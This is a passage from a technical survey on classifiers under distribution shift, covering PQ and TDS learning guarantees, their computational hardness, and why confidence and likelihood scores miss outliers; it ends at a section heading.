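Suppose the class contains the cuts introduced at the start, which assign 1 below some point and 0 from there up. Among 1,000 training examples, the largest with label 1 is 4 and the smallest with label 0 is 6, and h cuts at 5. Of 1,000 test inputs, 200 lie between 4 and 5 and 100 between 5 and 6. With ε = 0.05, Rejectron first finds a cut just above 4, which disagrees with h on 20% of test inputs, and rejects the inputs between 4 and 5. It then finds the cut at 6, which disagrees with h on another 10%, and rejects the inputs between 5 and 6. No further disagreement is possible, so it stops. If only 30 test inputs had been between 5 and 6, Rejectron would have accepted them, because they could add at most 3 percentage points to the error rate.

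A learner of cuts could have rejected everything between 4 and 6 without seeing any test inputs, since few inputs from P fall there. Suppose instead that inputs have label 1 inside an unknown interval and 0 outside it, and all 10,000 training examples have label 0. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples, and all test inputs could lie inside it. So without seeing the test inputs, the learner would have to reject almost everything.

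With 10,000 test inputs, the learner can reject the gaps that contain more than 100 of them and label everything else 0. The true interval lies within one gap, so the learner makes at most 100 errors, or 1%. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 100 test inputs, and even the 100 most probable gaps typically hold only about 6% of P.

### Error and rejection rates

Rejectron's error rate on the test inputs is at most ε because the true function f is one of the possible alternatives to h and agrees with h on all the training examples. If Rejectron accepted and mislabeled more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, f would disagree with h on those inputs and the algorithm would not stop.

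Rejectron also never rejects a training example. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the accepted region depends on a limited number of classifiers from the class. By VC theory, the rejection rate on P is then at most of order d·ln(n)/(ε·n). A smaller ε therefore means fewer errors but more rejections. Choosing ε to balance the two gives an error rate on new inputs from Q of at most 2ε* and a rejection rate on P of at most ε*, where

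ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals, which have VC dimension 2, a million examples of each kind guarantee at most 3.1% errors and 1.5% rejections with 95% confidence.

Both rates shrink roughly like √(d/n), whereas the error in ordinary realizable learning shrinks like d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do better, even if it knows Q exactly. A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose one of 100 rare points has label 1 and all other inputs have label 0. Each rare point has probability 1/10,000 under P, and Q is uniform over the 100 points. After 10,000 training examples, about 37 rare points have not appeared, and the one with label 1 may be among them. Rejecting all 37 would reject 0.37% of inputs from P, while labeling them all 0 could give an error rate of 1% on Q. In ordinary learning, where test inputs also come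 from P, labeling them all 0 would give an error rate of at most 0.01%.

The guarantee weakens further if no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best classifier can have an error rate of η on both P and Q, no learner can guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this bound is 5%.

### Test inputs chosen by an adversary

The test inputs don't have to come from a distribution. In a second version of the guarantee, nature draws n test inputs from P, and an adversary who knows h, the training data and the algorithm replaces as many of them as it likes. The learner then sees the altered test set and decides what to reject. Rejectron's error rate on this set and the share of the original inputs that it would reject are both at most

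√(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For intervals and a million inputs, this is 0.92% at 95% confidence.

An adversary's simplest attack is to find one input that h labels wrongly and submit it thousands of times. A classifier that decides what to reject before seeing the test set can't defend against this. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the attack on images of eight handwritten letters, making 3,000 nearly identical copies of one misclassified image per letter. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to reject uncertain inputs, had a 77% error rate on this test set, compared with 0.8% on one that included capital letters. A simple classifier trained to tell test inputs from training inputs allowed low error and rejection rates on both sets.

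That classifier is a simplified form of URejectron. URejectron looks for two classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and rejects the inputs where they disagree. Because it uses no labels, it can accompany a classifier with any number of classes, but it may reject inputs whose labels could have been determined from the training data.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) adapts Rejectron to neural networks and decision trees. The original handles only two labels, repeats each training example about n times, and has no safeguard against overfitting. Instead of repeating examples, the adapted version gives disagreements on test inputs a small weight, and it stops training if accuracy on held-out ID data falls. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected counterpart of CIFAR-10, adding more classifiers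 raised accuracy on the images where all of them agreed. This supports the method in practice, but Rejectron's theoretical guarantee no longer applies, because training a network does not reliably find the alternative classifier that disagrees most.

### Reliable learning and computational hardness

Finding that alternative can also be intractable in theory. Rejectron does it by giving every accepted test input the opposite of h's label and searching for the classifier with the fewest errors on this artificial dataset. This search is an agnostic learning problem, which is NP-hard for some very simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021) asked in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* whether PQ learning requires agnostic learning.

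They proved that it is equivalent, up to polynomial factors in running time, to reliable agnostic learning. In that problem the labels can be arbitrarily noisy, but the learner must almost never assign 1 to an example labeled 0. It must also miss almost as few of the 1s as the best classifier in the class that never makes that mistake. The learner must be able to do the same with the labels swapped.

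Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses a reliable learner to reject test inputs. It trains a classifier and handles the inputs that the classifier labels 0 separately from those it labels 1. For the inputs labeled 0, it combines training examples with test inputs that it relabels 1. The reliable learner then finds a region that contains many test inputs but almost no training examples with label 0. The algorithm rejects this region and repeats. As long as many of the remaining test inputs truly have label 1, f would separate them from those training examples, so the reliable learner can find more to reject.

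Handling each side of the classifier separately can let the learner reject inputs it would otherwise miss. Suppose the class contains all lines through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the test set also contains v and −v in another direction. The labels of v and −v are unknown, so the learner should reject them. No line through the origin separates u and −u from v and −v, because every such line puts opposite points on opposite sides. But each side of the classifier's line contains only one point from each pair, and another line through the origin can separate those two.

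In the other direction, a PQ learner can solve a reliable learning problem by treating the examples labeled 0 as training data and those labeled 1 as unlabeled test inputs. The resulting classifier assigns 1 to any input the PQ learner rejects or labels 1. It rarely assigns 1 to an example labeled 0, because a PQ learner rejects few training inputs and can also keep its errors on them low.

The equivalence makes PQ learning hard even for conjunctions (rules such as "feature 3 and feature 8 are both present"), which are easy to learn in the ordinary PAC setting. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would yield an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, which combine several conjunctions with "or". Valiant posed the problem of learning DNF formulas in 1984, and it was still open when Klivans, Patel and colleagues discussed it in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning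 with Distribution Shift* (2026). For half-spaces, PQ learning with error ε is at least as hard as PAC learning an intersection of about 1/ε half-spaces, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known even for an intersection of two.

PQ learning still appears easier than agnostic learning. Parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s among certain features is odd, have a simple PQ learner. It accepts only inputs that are sums, modulo 2, of training inputs, because the training labels determine the labels of those inputs. Agnostic learning of parities is so hard that some cryptographic systems rely on its difficulty.

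### Efficient algorithms with more information

One way to avoid the hardness is to let the learner ask for labels of inputs it constructs. Klivans and colleagues show that such queries make half-spaces PQ-learnable in polynomial time for any P and Q. The learner first transforms the data so that enough training inputs lie far from the boundary. It then estimates the boundary's direction from the labels of random points, rejects inputs too close to the boundary, and repeats the process on the training inputs it has not yet covered. As with the earlier queries, an expert may be unable to label artificial inputs.

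Another way is to assume a simple training distribution while leaving the test distribution arbitrary. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives algorithms for training inputs that are Gaussian or uniform over binary strings. For half-spaces whose boundary passes through the centre of Gaussian data, the learner can estimate the boundary accurately and reject inputs near it, without using test inputs. If the boundary is far from the centre, nearly all training examples have the same label, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the boundary's direction from the labels. Test inputs could then lie far beyond the boundary, on the side with almost no training examples.

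The learner therefore looks for low-degree polynomials, such as projections onto a direction, whose values are much more spread out on the test inputs than under the training distribution. It rejects the inputs where such a polynomial takes extreme values, since nearly all of them come from the new part of the test distribution. It repeats this until no polynomial has too large an average square on the remaining inputs. A polynomial that fits the training labels well then also predicts well on the accepted test inputs.

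With k features, this takes time k^O(log(1/ε)) for half-spaces without label errors. With label errors, the bound is about k^(1/ε⁴), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in k for a fixed ε, but the algorithm is not practical because 1/ε⁴ is 160,000 at ε = 0.05. The error bound with label errors is of order λ/η + ε, where η is the permitted rejection rate on P and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that one classifier can achieve. If λ is known, choosing η = √λ gives a bound of order √λ on the rejection rate and √λ + ε on the error rate. This matches the earlier lower bound up to a constant.

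The outlier removal also tolerates small shifts, because its rejection rate on Q grows roughly in proportion to the total variation distance from P. Other methods accept or reject a whole test set, and Goel and colleagues use the same procedure to make them more tolerant of shifts.

### Stopping a sequence of actions

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, in which a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from an expert's demonstrations. For example, the training data may record what drivers saw and how they steered, while dashcam footage from a new city shows only what drivers saw. The learned policy can stop and hand over control. It must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one its performance before stopping must be close to the expert's over the same stretch.

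The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy and a small set of others, called validators, that all fit the demonstrations. It follows the first policy until any validator would act differently. If K validators and one further policy are drawn at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry the chance that the further policy disagrees with the first policy before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). A result from game theory turns this into a way of choosing validators that works for every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's. With 99 validators, the average failure rate on the unlabeled trajectories is at most 1%.

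For deterministic policies and costs with a fixed upper limit, the number of trajectories needed grows like ln|Π|/ε², where |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and doesn't otherwise depend on trajectory length. Running Rejectron separately at each of 100 steps would multiply the number needed by about 10,000. If the expert's policy is stochastic, even a single step requires at least on the order of 1/ε³ labeled examples.

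### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorems concern learners that must flag outliers, whereas a PQ learner only has to avoid wrong labels. In the earlier example, ID inputs were 1 or 2 and every outlier was 2. If 2 has label 0 in the training data, a PQ learner can accept every 2 and label it correctly without deciding which ones are outliers. In the example with cuts, a PQ learner would also accept a test input of 50, which is far outside the training data, because every cut that fits the training examples gives 50 the label 0.

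The guarantee relies on f giving the correct label for every test input. A horse shown to a cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label, so the guarantee does not cover it. If every classifier that fits the training photographs labels the horse a cat, Rejectron accepts it.

PQ learning can also be used for OOD detection if label 1 means ID and label 0 means outlier. All the training examples then have label 1, so this is the positive-and-unlabeled learning described earlier, with the test inputs as the log. If 10% of the test inputs are outliers, an error rate of 1% on Q means that at most 10% of the outliers are missed. The guarantee again requires that a perfect detector exist, so it doesn't cover the example with 1 and 2, where the point 2 would need both labels.

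## Can a whole test set be certified before its predictions are trusted?

A hospital with undiagnosed scans of its own patients may want to know whether a classifier trained elsewhere labels them accurately overall. It may not need to know which scans are unusual. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) introduced TDS learning for this problem. A TDS learner accepts or rejects the entire test set, while a PQ learner decides about each input separately.

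### The definition of TDS learning

As in PQ learning, the learner gets labeled training examples from P and unlabeled test inputs from Q, and an unknown function f from a known class gives the correct labels for both. The learner either rejects the test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier h. For every Q, two conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, h mislabels at most a fraction ε of inputs from Q.
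- Completeness: if Q is the same as P, the learner accepts.

A learner that always rejects is sound, and an ordinary PAC learner that always accepts is complete. Meeting both conditions is harder because the learner has no test labels to check h against.

If Q differs from P but h is still accurate, the definition lets the learner accept or reject. The learner can't accept every harmless shift, because unlabeled data do not always show whether a shift is harmless. In the earlier example with cuts, the training data show that inputs up to 4 have label 1 and inputs from 6 upwards have label 0, and h cuts at 5. Suppose all test inputs lie between 4 and 5. Then h is right about all of them if the true cut is at 5.5, and wrong about all of them if it is just above 4. A sound learner has to reject in both cases. If all test inputs are at 50, where the label is certain to be 0, the learner can safely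 accept.

Very small shifts rarely lead to rejection. If one test input in 100,000 comes from a new source and the learner uses 10,000 test inputs, the chance that any of them comes from that source is below 10%. The shift therefore raises the rejection rate by less than 10 percentage points.

Testing whether P and Q are equal takes a number of examples exponential in the number of features, even in simple cases. TDS learners instead check only properties of Q that affect the error of h.

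### Matching moments

The main method compares moments, which are averages of products of features, such as x₁² or x₁x₂x₃. The degree of a moment is the number of factors in the product.

Suppose P is Gaussian and f is a half-space that assigns 1 only to inputs at least four standard deviations from the centre in one fixed direction. About three training inputs in 100,000 lie that far out, so a sample of 1,000 probably contains only the label 0, and the learner can't infer the direction from it. The learner can label every test input 0, but it must first make sure that few of them lie beyond the unseen boundary.

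Let z be an input's position along the unknown direction, in standard deviations. Then f is between 0 and z⁴/256, since z⁴/256 is at least 1 when z is at least 4. Under P the average of z⁴ is 3, so the average of z⁴/256 is 1.2%. If the test data have the same moments of degree four, this average is also 1.2% under Q, so at most 1.2% of test inputs can have label 1. The learner doesn't need to know the direction, because these moments determine the average of z⁴ in every direction.

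Matching moments of degree eight lowers the bound to 0.16%, but with 100 features there are about 330 billion such moments, compared with about 4.4 million of degree four.

The general method uses labels −1 and 1. Each f in the class must lie between two polynomials of degree ℓ, with p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up on every input, and the average of (p_up − p_down)² under P must be small. These polynomials appear only in the proof, so the learner does not have to find them. The learner compares moments up to degree 2ℓ and rejects if any differ noticeably. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial p of degree ℓ to the training labels by least squares and uses the sign of p as its classifier.

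Since f lies between the two polynomials, every input satisfies

(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p_down)² + 2(p_up − p_down)².

Both terms on the right are polynomials of degree at most 2ℓ, so their averages are about the same under Q as under P. Suppose the average of (p_up − p_down)² under P is 0.005. The fitted p is at least as close to f as p_down is, so its average squared error under P is also at most 0.005, and the average of (p − p_down)² is at most 0.02. Under Q, the average of (p − f)² is then at most 2 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.05. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, (p − f)² is at least 1, so h mislabels at most 5% of test inputs, apart from sampling error.

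*A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) used a similar test in a setting without distribution shift, to check whether data meet the assumptions of an agnostic learning algorithm. In that setting, only the average gap between the two polynomials has to be small. The TDS proof needs the average squared gap to be small, because the absolute difference between two polynomials is not itself a polynomial.

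*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement. Its learner trains h first, then multiplies each product of features by h(x) and compares the averages on training and test data. The probability that h and f disagree is (1 − E[h·f])/2, and h·f is at least h·p_up − (p_up − p_down) for every input. If the averages match, they therefore limit how often h can disagree with any f in the class on test data. This made TDS learning exponentially faster for constant-depth circuits. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) supplies enclosing polynomials for geometric classes that depend on only a few directions in the data.

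### Checking the region of uncertainty

Two distributions can share many moments and still be very different. Suppose one sixth of test inputs are −√3, two thirds are 0 and one sixth are √3. This distribution has the same moments as a standard normal up to degree five. If the training data show only that a cut lies somewhere between 1.70 and 1.75, h may mislabel every input at √3 (about 1.73), or one sixth of the test set. Comparing moments of degree six would reveal the difference, but counting the test inputs between 1.70 and 1.75 is simpler.

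In general, the learner can accept a test set if few of its inputs fall in the region where classifiers that nearly fit the training data disagree with one another. This check takes polynomial time for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the centre of Gaussian data.

The method fails if the boundary may be far from the centre. With d features and a boundary at distance √d, the learner cannot determine the boundary's direction without exponentially many training examples. The region of disagreement then contains a substantial share of ordinary Gaussian inputs, so the learner would reject even without a shift. Klivans and colleagues therefore use this method only when both labels appear in the training data. If all the labels are the same, their learner outputs that label everywhere and matches moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε), as in the example with z⁴.

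Research on domain adaptation had long compared P and Q by their discrepancy distance, which is the largest difference between how often two classifiers in the class disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. Computing it may require going through every pair of classifiers. A localized version fixes h and considers only a set N(h) of classifiers that might be the true one:

sup over f in N(h) of (Pr_Q[h ≠ f] − Pr_P[h ≠ f]).

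If the true f is in N(h), the test error of h is at most its training error plus this quantity. A smaller N(h) makes the test easier but requires more precise training.

*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) extends the method to intersections of half-spaces, such as the rectangle of normal temperature and pressure for the factory machine. The learner first uses the training data to find a few directions that approximately determine all the boundaries. It then lists candidate intersections and keeps those with few training errors. A test on the unlabeled data ensures that at least one candidate is accurate on Q, but does not identify which one. If all the candidates agree on nearly all test inputs, they must all be accurate and the learner can output any of them; otherwise, it rejects the test set.

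For intersections where each label has probability at least ε under P, Chandrasekaran and colleagues need only check that few test inputs lie near the boundary of the learned region and that few lie very far from the centre. If the training error is small enough, h and f cannot differ anywhere else. The learner therefore accepts many shifted test sets, including some with several clusters or many extreme values. The two checks take polynomial time, so a hospital could run them on a classifier that a developer had trained using much more computation.

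### Running times and lower bounds

The table gives running times for Gaussian training data without label errors. "Balanced" means that each label has probability at least ε under P. The lower bounds apply to statistical-query algorithms, which use test data only through estimated averages. Such algorithms include moment matching and most forms of gradient descent.

| Class | Running time | Lower bound |
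|---|---|---|
| One half-space through the centre | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | – |
| One half-space anywhere | d^O(log(1/ε)) | About d^log(1/ε) |
| Two half-spaces through the centre, not balanced | – | Not polynomial |
| k half-spaces through the centre, balanced | (dk/ε)^O(k) + d·(k/ε)^O(k²) | – |
| k half-spaces anywhere, balanced | d³·2^poly(k/ε) + d^O(log(k/ε))·(k/ε)^O(k²) | About d^log(1/ε) for k = 2 |

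For balanced intersections through the centre, the time is close to the best known for ordinary PAC learning without label errors.

The lower bound for one half-space comes from the case where every training example has the same label. The test data may look Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, where a small cluster lies beyond the unseen boundary. The learner must accept a truly Gaussian test set, but it must either reject this one or label the cluster correctly. If the low-degree moments in the hidden direction match those of a Gaussian, a statistical-query algorithm needs either extremely precise averages or a huge number of them to detect the cluster.

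Requiring balance rules out this case for one half-space but not for two. One boundary can divide the training data evenly while the other is so far out that no training example lies beyond it. An ordinary PAC learner can ignore the distant boundary, but a TDS learner cannot, because test inputs may lie beyond it.

These d^log(1/ε) bounds hold only for very high accuracy, with ε at most about 1/d⁴, and only when the number of training examples is limited. The polynomial-time checks of Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not contradict them, because training for those checks needs a number of examples exponential in 1/ε, which is enough to reveal distant boundaries.

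Some richer classes have no efficient TDS learner. Klivans and colleagues (2023) prove that TDS learning of convex sets under Gaussian training data takes at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples when ε and δ are at most 0.1 and d is large enough. The same bound holds for monotone functions of binary features, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. Agnostic learning of either class takes only about 2^√d time for fixed ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent.

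### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient TDS algorithms for networks that predict numbers instead of labels. The learner draws reference inputs from both the training and the test data, and describes every input by its kernel similarity to each of them. It then checks, on fresh data, whether any weighted sum of these similarities has a noticeably larger average square under Q than under P.

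If not, the learner accepts. Both its own predictor and the best network are approximately weighted sums of this kind, and so is their difference. Since that difference is small on training data, it must also be small on test data.

For bounded training inputs and one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and the size of the labels. A single ReLU unit adds a factor of 2^O(1/ε). For networks of depth t with k units in the first hidden layer and any activation functions of limited slope, the factor is about 2^(k√k·2^(t−1)/ε). With one hidden layer of 100 units and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This proves that certification is possible in principle for such networks, but the algorithm could not run on one of that size.

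The results hold when the network's weights are bounded and extreme values of the kernel's features are rare in the training data. They also require a limit on the size of the test labels, which no one can verify from unlabeled data. This kind of limit is necessary because a test input too rare to appear in the sample could have a label so large that it dominates the squared error.

### From rejecting test sets to rejecting inputs

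A PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner that accepts the test set if the PQ learner rejects few of its inputs. If the PQ learner rejects 2% of test inputs and accepts but mislabels another 1%, the error on the whole test set is at most 3%.

In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved the converse for TDS learners that work with every training distribution. If such a learner accepts the test set, its classifier meets the PQ guarantee without rejecting any inputs. If it rejects the test set, it has detected a difference between P and Q, which the proof uses to decide which individual inputs to reject.

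Suppose the learner uses 1,000 test inputs and accepts 99% of test sets from P but only 49% of those from Q. Replacing the inputs in a set from P one at a time with inputs from Q lowers the acceptance rate by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 points or more. A weak distinguisher can put a new input in that position, fill the earlier positions from Q and the later ones from P, and accept the input if the learner accepts the set. It will accept inputs from P slightly more often than inputs from Q.

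Boosting can combine many weak distinguishers into a strong one, but standard boosting reweights the data as it goes along. If the TDS learner accepts the reweighted data, the result is a classifier that may be inaccurate on Q itself, and there is no new distinguisher with which to continue. Klivans and colleagues instead use the weak distinguishers to split the input space into regions, and run the TDS learner again on the data in each region. They stop splitting a region in three cases:

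- If the TDS learner accepts there, they use its classifier for that region.
- If almost no training inputs fall there, they reject every input in the region.
- If almost no test inputs fall there, they accept the region with an arbitrary label, because mistakes there add little to the error.

Otherwise, the learner's rejection yields a new weak distinguisher, which splits the region further. For a learner that uses m examples, the conversion takes on the order of m²·ln(1/ε) rounds. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4.6 million rounds, ignoring constants, so the conversion is impractical even though it takes polynomial time.

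The TDS learner has to work with every training distribution because each split changes the distribution. A Gaussian restricted to one part of a split is no longer Gaussian, so this method does not turn algorithms designed for Gaussian data into PQ learners.

PQ learning is hard for conjunctions and half-spaces, so by the equivalence, TDS learning without assumptions on the training data is also hard for them. Half-spaces remain hard even if every input lies a reasonable distance from the boundary.

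The learner described earlier, which queries the labels of artificial inputs, avoids this hardness for half-spaces because any PQ learner also gives a TDS learner. It makes all its queries before it receives the test set, and with high probability every label it assigns is correct. Earlier work showed that learners with this stronger guarantee need exponentially many queries if the queries must stay within a ball of limited radius, but this learner can query any point.

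### Label errors and shift multiaccuracy

If no classifier in the class is perfect, the guarantee again depends on λ, the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in the class achieves. The 2023 bound on the test error was 32λ + ε. In 2024, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced it to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class. Some dependence on λ is unavoidable. If the test inputs follow P but all have the opposite labels, the learner can't detect the change from unlabeled data and has to accept.

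Without any shift, λ is 2·opt, so the 2024 bound becomes 3·opt + ε. If opt is 10%, a TDS learner may have an error rate of up to 30% plus ε, while an ordinary agnostic learner has an error rate of at most 10%.

In November 2026, Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a stricter requirement. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is

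sup over f in the class of (Pr_Q[h ≠ f] − Pr_P[y ≠ f]),

where y is the training label. If this error is at most ε, h disagrees with each f on test inputs at most ε more often than the training labels do on training inputs. The definition does not involve test labels.

Let f* be the classifier that achieves λ. The rate at which h disagrees with f* on test inputs is at most the training error of f* plus ε. The test error of h is at most this rate plus the test error of f*, so it is at most λ + ε. Without a shift, this bound is 2·opt + ε, or 20% plus ε in the example.

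A lower shift multiaccuracy error does not always mean fewer mistakes. Suppose 90% of training scans are normal, the test scans come from the same distribution, and the class contains only two classifiers, "always normal" and "always abnormal". "Always normal" misclassifies 10% of scans. Its shift multiaccuracy error is also 10%, because it disagrees with "always abnormal" on every scan, while the training labels disagree with "always abnormal" on 90%. A predictor that says "normal" at random 90% of the time has a shift multiaccuracy error of zero but misclassifies 18% of scans.

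If the labels change so that every test scan is abnormal, the random predictor is wrong 90% of the time, while "always normal" is wrong every time. Stavropoulos proves that the shift multiaccuracy error is the largest amount by which the test error can exceed λ under any labeling of the test inputs.

The existing algorithms meet the new requirement if only their training phase is changed. Another procedure turns any learner that meets this requirement into an ordinary agnostic learner with excess error of order √ε, so known lower bounds for agnostic learning also apply here. For half-spaces and Gaussian training data, statistical-query algorithms need at least d^Ω(1/ε) time, and the best known algorithm takes about d^(1/ε²).

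The number of examples needed depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its classifiers can match random labels on m inputs from P. If this complexity is at most ε, on the order of m · poly(1/ε) examples are enough. If it is above a constant multiple of ε, every learner needs at least on the order of √m examples, provided the class contains a constant classifier and the opposite of each of its members.

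An example shows where √m comes from. Suppose a million inputs are drawn from P and split at random into two halves. If the complexity is high, some classifier in the class outputs 1 noticeably more often on one half than on the other. Let Q be uniform over the half where this classifier's rate of 1s differs more from its rate under P. A few hundred draws from Q probably contain no repeats, so they look like fresh inputs from P and the learner has to accept them. But if every training label is 1, h must also output 1 almost everywhere. It then disagrees with that classifier, or with its opposite, noticeably more often under Q than the training labels do under P.

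The learner therefore has to check whether each classifier in the class has about the same average output on the two distributions. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* studies this problem, and Stavropoulos later shows that combining such a test with an ordinary agnostic learner is enough for TDS learning.

### What is missing for practice

The efficient algorithms need training data with a known structure, such as a Gaussian distribution, uniform binary features or bounded inputs with few extreme values. Photographs and medical scans do not follow such simple distributions. For some classes, the learner can also test the training data and reject if the assumption fails, but it would then reject most real datasets. The hardness results show that we cannot simply drop assumptions on the training data, even for half-spaces.

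Developers also rarely know a class that contains the correct labeling rule and is simple enough to certify. Comparing a deep network's internal features on training and test data may reveal a shift, but none of these theorems gives a useful error bound from such a comparison for a network of realistic size.

Unlabeled data cannot show whether the labeling rule has stayed the same. If the new hospital uses a stricter definition of "abnormal", its scans may pass every test while the classifier mislabels many of them. A few test labels can be more informative here than a large unlabeled sample. If a doctor checks 59 randomly chosen scans and finds no errors, the classifier's error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution or the class.

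A test set can pass even if it consists entirely of inputs unlike the training data, provided that h labels them correctly, so acceptance does not mean that the set is free of OOD inputs. As in PQ learning, the guarantee does not cover inputs that have no correct label.

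## Why do likelihood and confidence scores miss some outliers?

Most detectors in use compute a score for each input and apply a threshold, without certifying that the result is correct. In-distribution data can be used to set the false-alarm rate, but how many outliers the detector misses depends on which score it uses.

### Five common scores

A neural-network classifier turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, and combines them into one score per class, called a logit. The table shows how each common detector uses these numbers and what must be true of outliers for the detector to work.

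| Detector | Calculation | What must be true of outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax share | The largest share after applying softmax to the logits | The classifier is unsure of their class |
| Energy | T·ln(e^(f₁/T) + … + e^(f_K/T)) for logits f₁ to f_K | Their logits are lower overall |
| Mahalanobis distance | Smallest value of (z − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_c) over classes c, for features z, class means μ_c and shared covariance Σ | Their features are far from every class mean |
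| Nearest neighbours | Distance from the input's features to those of the k-th nearest training example | Their features lie where few training examples do |
| Generative likelihood | Density under a model trained to imitate ID inputs | Their density is low, and the model estimates it well |

These conditions all concern outliers, so a developer with only ID data cannot confirm them. The best possible score is the ratio of the outlier density to the ID density, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also notes, and the developer cannot compute this ratio either.

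Another weakness of the energy score is that it measures the overall level of the logits, which the usual classification loss does not directly control. Adding 10 to every logit raises the energy score by 10 but leaves the softmax shares unchanged, and the loss depends only on those shares.

### A case where the right score is known

*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) compares these scores when each ID class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Suppose two equally common classes have means −2 and 2 and standard deviation 1. For an input x, the best classifier's larger softmax probability is then 1/(1 + e^(−4|x|)). One network that produces these probabilities has logits 2x − 2 and −2x − 2.

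| Input x | ID density | Softmax share | Energy score (T = 1) | GEM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.5 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.9997 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | over 0.9999 | 8.0 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | over 0.9999 | 18.0 | −32.0 |

The softmax detector flags the input 0 before it flags 5, although the density at 0 is 24 times as high as at 5. The energy score is highest at 10, where in-distribution inputs practically never occur.

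Morteza and Li's score, GEM, replaces each logit in the energy formula with minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance to that class. GEM equals the logarithm of the in-distribution density plus a constant, so thresholding it accepts the inputs whose density is above a certain level. This rule is optimal when outliers are uniformly distributed.

The Mahalanobis distance gives nearly the same ranking as GEM. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) claims that the Mahalanobis ranking matches the density ranking exactly, but the inputs 0 and 4 are a counterexample. Both are 2 away from the nearest class mean, yet the density at 0 is twice as high because both classes contribute to it. With K equally common classes, the densities of two inputs at the same distance can differ by at most a factor of K.

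Morteza and Li tested GEM and the Mahalanobis distance by fitting Gaussians to a network's features. Averaged over six outlier datasets, both missed about 37% of outliers with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 57% with CIFAR-100, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The energy score missed 33% and 74%, and the softmax score missed 51% and 80%. Since the energy score did better than GEM on CIFAR-10, the assumptions that make GEM optimal cannot all have held there.

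### Why classifiers become confident far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that nearly all ReLU classifiers assign high softmax probabilities to distant inputs, so the problem is not limited to Gaussian data.

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As α grows, the input αx moves outwards along a ray. The ray cannot re-enter a convex region it has left, so beyond some point it stays in a single region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class's lead over the others grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. If no two classes have the same linear part in any region,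 ties occur only for a negligible set of directions.

With two classes, if the larger logit's lead over the other grows by 1 per unit of distance, it reaches 10 after ten units, where the softmax confidence is at least 0.9999. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1,000 only moves this point 1,000 times further out. The energy score can fail here too, because it grows without limit along any ray where at least one logit does.

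A classifier's confidence far from its training data depends on the type of network. In a radial basis function network, each training example's contribution to the logits shrinks like e^(−γr²) with its distance r from the input. Far from all examples, every logit is close to zero, so the K classes get nearly equal probabilities. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for ReLU networks by adding an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data.

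Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. They also propose training the network to give low-confidence predictions on noise images, including the most confidently classified image near each one. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets. But an unfamiliar photograph may not be far from the training data, and neither theorem covers that case.

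### House numbers that looked more likely than the training data

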